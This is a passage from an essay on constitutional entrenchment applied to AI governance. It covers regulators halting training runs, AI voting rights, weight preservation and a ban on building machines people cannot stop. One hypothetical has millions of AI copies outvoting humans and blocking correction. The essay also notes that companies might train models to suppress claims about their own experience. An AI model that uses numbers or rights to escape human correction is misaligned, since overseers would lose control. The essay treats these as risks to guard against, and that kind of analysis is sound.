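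New Zealand, where Popper wrote *The Open Society*, has a milder arrangement. Since 1956 it has required the votes of three-quarters of all members of parliament, or a majority in a referendum, to change a few electoral rules, such as the voting age, the secret ballot and the length of a parliament's term. Parliament can change almost everything else by a simple majority.

In November 2022 New Zealand's parliament voted to amend a bill on water services so that privatising the pipes and reservoirs would require the agreement of 60 per cent of its members. Public ownership of water was popular, but constitutional lawyers objected that the government was using entrenchment to protect its own policy from later voters. Within two weeks the government agreed to remove the amendment.

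The lawyers' objection suggests that a society should make something hard to change only if it protects people's ability to correct mistakes. Free elections, independent courts, the freedom to publish criticism and an outside inspector's right to see an AI company's records all meet that test. A policy on who owns the water pipes doesn't, however sensible it is, because voters could reverse it at a later election if it turned out to be a mistake.

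Without such a rule, the United States came close to protecting slavery permanently. In March 1861, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped that a promise no one could break would prevent a civil war, but the enslaved people it would have harmed had no vote. Several states ratified the amendment before the war made it irrelevant.

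The rule may be too narrow. A ban on torture protects correction when the victims are critics of the government, but that isn't the main reason to ban torture, and few Germans would defend the dignity clause by saying it helps them find mistakes. Someone could reasonably entrench a few basic rights because violating them is unforgivable. But almost everyone who wants to make a policy permanent thinks violating it would be unforgivable, so the exceptions should be few and old enough for opponents to have had a proper chance to argue against them.

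### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. Doctors call it a *Ulysses contract* when a patient who has periods of severe mental illness agrees, while well, to be treated during the next one even if he refuses at the time.

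An AI company could make such a contract. Before a large training run, it might give a regulator the power to stop the run if a particular test goes badly, knowing that it will be tempted to continue once it has spent a billion dollars and a rival is catching up. The regulator has to hold this power because a company that can rewrite its own safety policy could remove the restriction when it wants to continue.

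Ulysses had foreseen a particular temptation, his crew could untie him once the ship was past the island, and he bound only himself. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, who made the comparison with constitutions famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), later doubted it because the people who write constitutions are mostly binding others. A generation that made its AI policy permanent would also be binding its descendants. That would be easier to justify if it protected only their power to decide, since they are likely to want that power whatever else they want.

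### Rights for AI systems

Suppose a country of 50 million voters becomes convinced that AI systems are conscious and gives each one a vote. A company then starts 60 million copies of its model. The human voters may soon realise their mistake, but they can't correct it without the consent of the copies, who are now the majority. In his Forethought essay on making the future better, MacAskill notes that AI systems could outnumber people very quickly, and that giving them too many rights too early could make people more likely to lose control.

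Permanently denying digital beings rights could be just as bad. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so a law that made them property forever might wrong nearly everyone who ever lives. The wrong would also be hard to detect. He expects companies to train their models not to ask for rights, because the companies profit from owning them. If they do, nobody will be able to infer from a model's silence whether it has been wronged.

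Under the rule about correction, neither answer should be permanent. Ordinary laws could give AI systems protections that are easy to withdraw, such as a ban on treatment that might make them suffer, if they are capable of suffering. It makes sense to require much more evidence and a much larger majority before giving them votes, because a mistake there would remove the majority that could reverse it.

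The means of finding out could be entrenched sooner. One rule might stop companies from training models to give a fixed answer about their own experience, and let independent researchers examine the models. Another might forbid companies from deleting a model's weights while the question is open, since storage is cheap and a deleted model couldn't benefit if people later changed their minds. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists.

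### A permanent ban on superintelligence

While nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a ban on building one protects people's ability to correct mistakes, so it qualifies for entrenchment. Suppose that a simple majority of the twelve states could lift the ban, and that each year there is a 3 per cent chance that they do so before it is safe. Over 30 years, the chance that they lift it too early is 60 per cent. If requiring nine states cuts the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent, the 30-year chance falls to 14 per cent. Four states could then keep the ban in place after it had stopped being useful, and many people might die as a result. There is still good reason to make the ban harder to lift than to keep, because people can later lift a ban that has lasted too long, but they may not survive lifting one too early.

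It doesn't justify making the ban on building superintelligence unchangeable. If researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, people who wanted its benefits could get them only by breaking the law. After breaking one entrenched rule for a good reason, they would find it easier to break the one that protects elections.

A better rule to make permanent is that nobody may build a machine people could not stop. It would forbid superintelligence now but allow it, without an amendment, once people had learned to control it. The states could keep a specific ban alongside this rule, which nine of them could lift. Someone would still have to decide whether people could stop a particular machine, and a company with a trillion dollars at stake would try hard to influence the decision. So the people who decide should have to publish their reasons before construction starts, and the states should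 be able to replace them.
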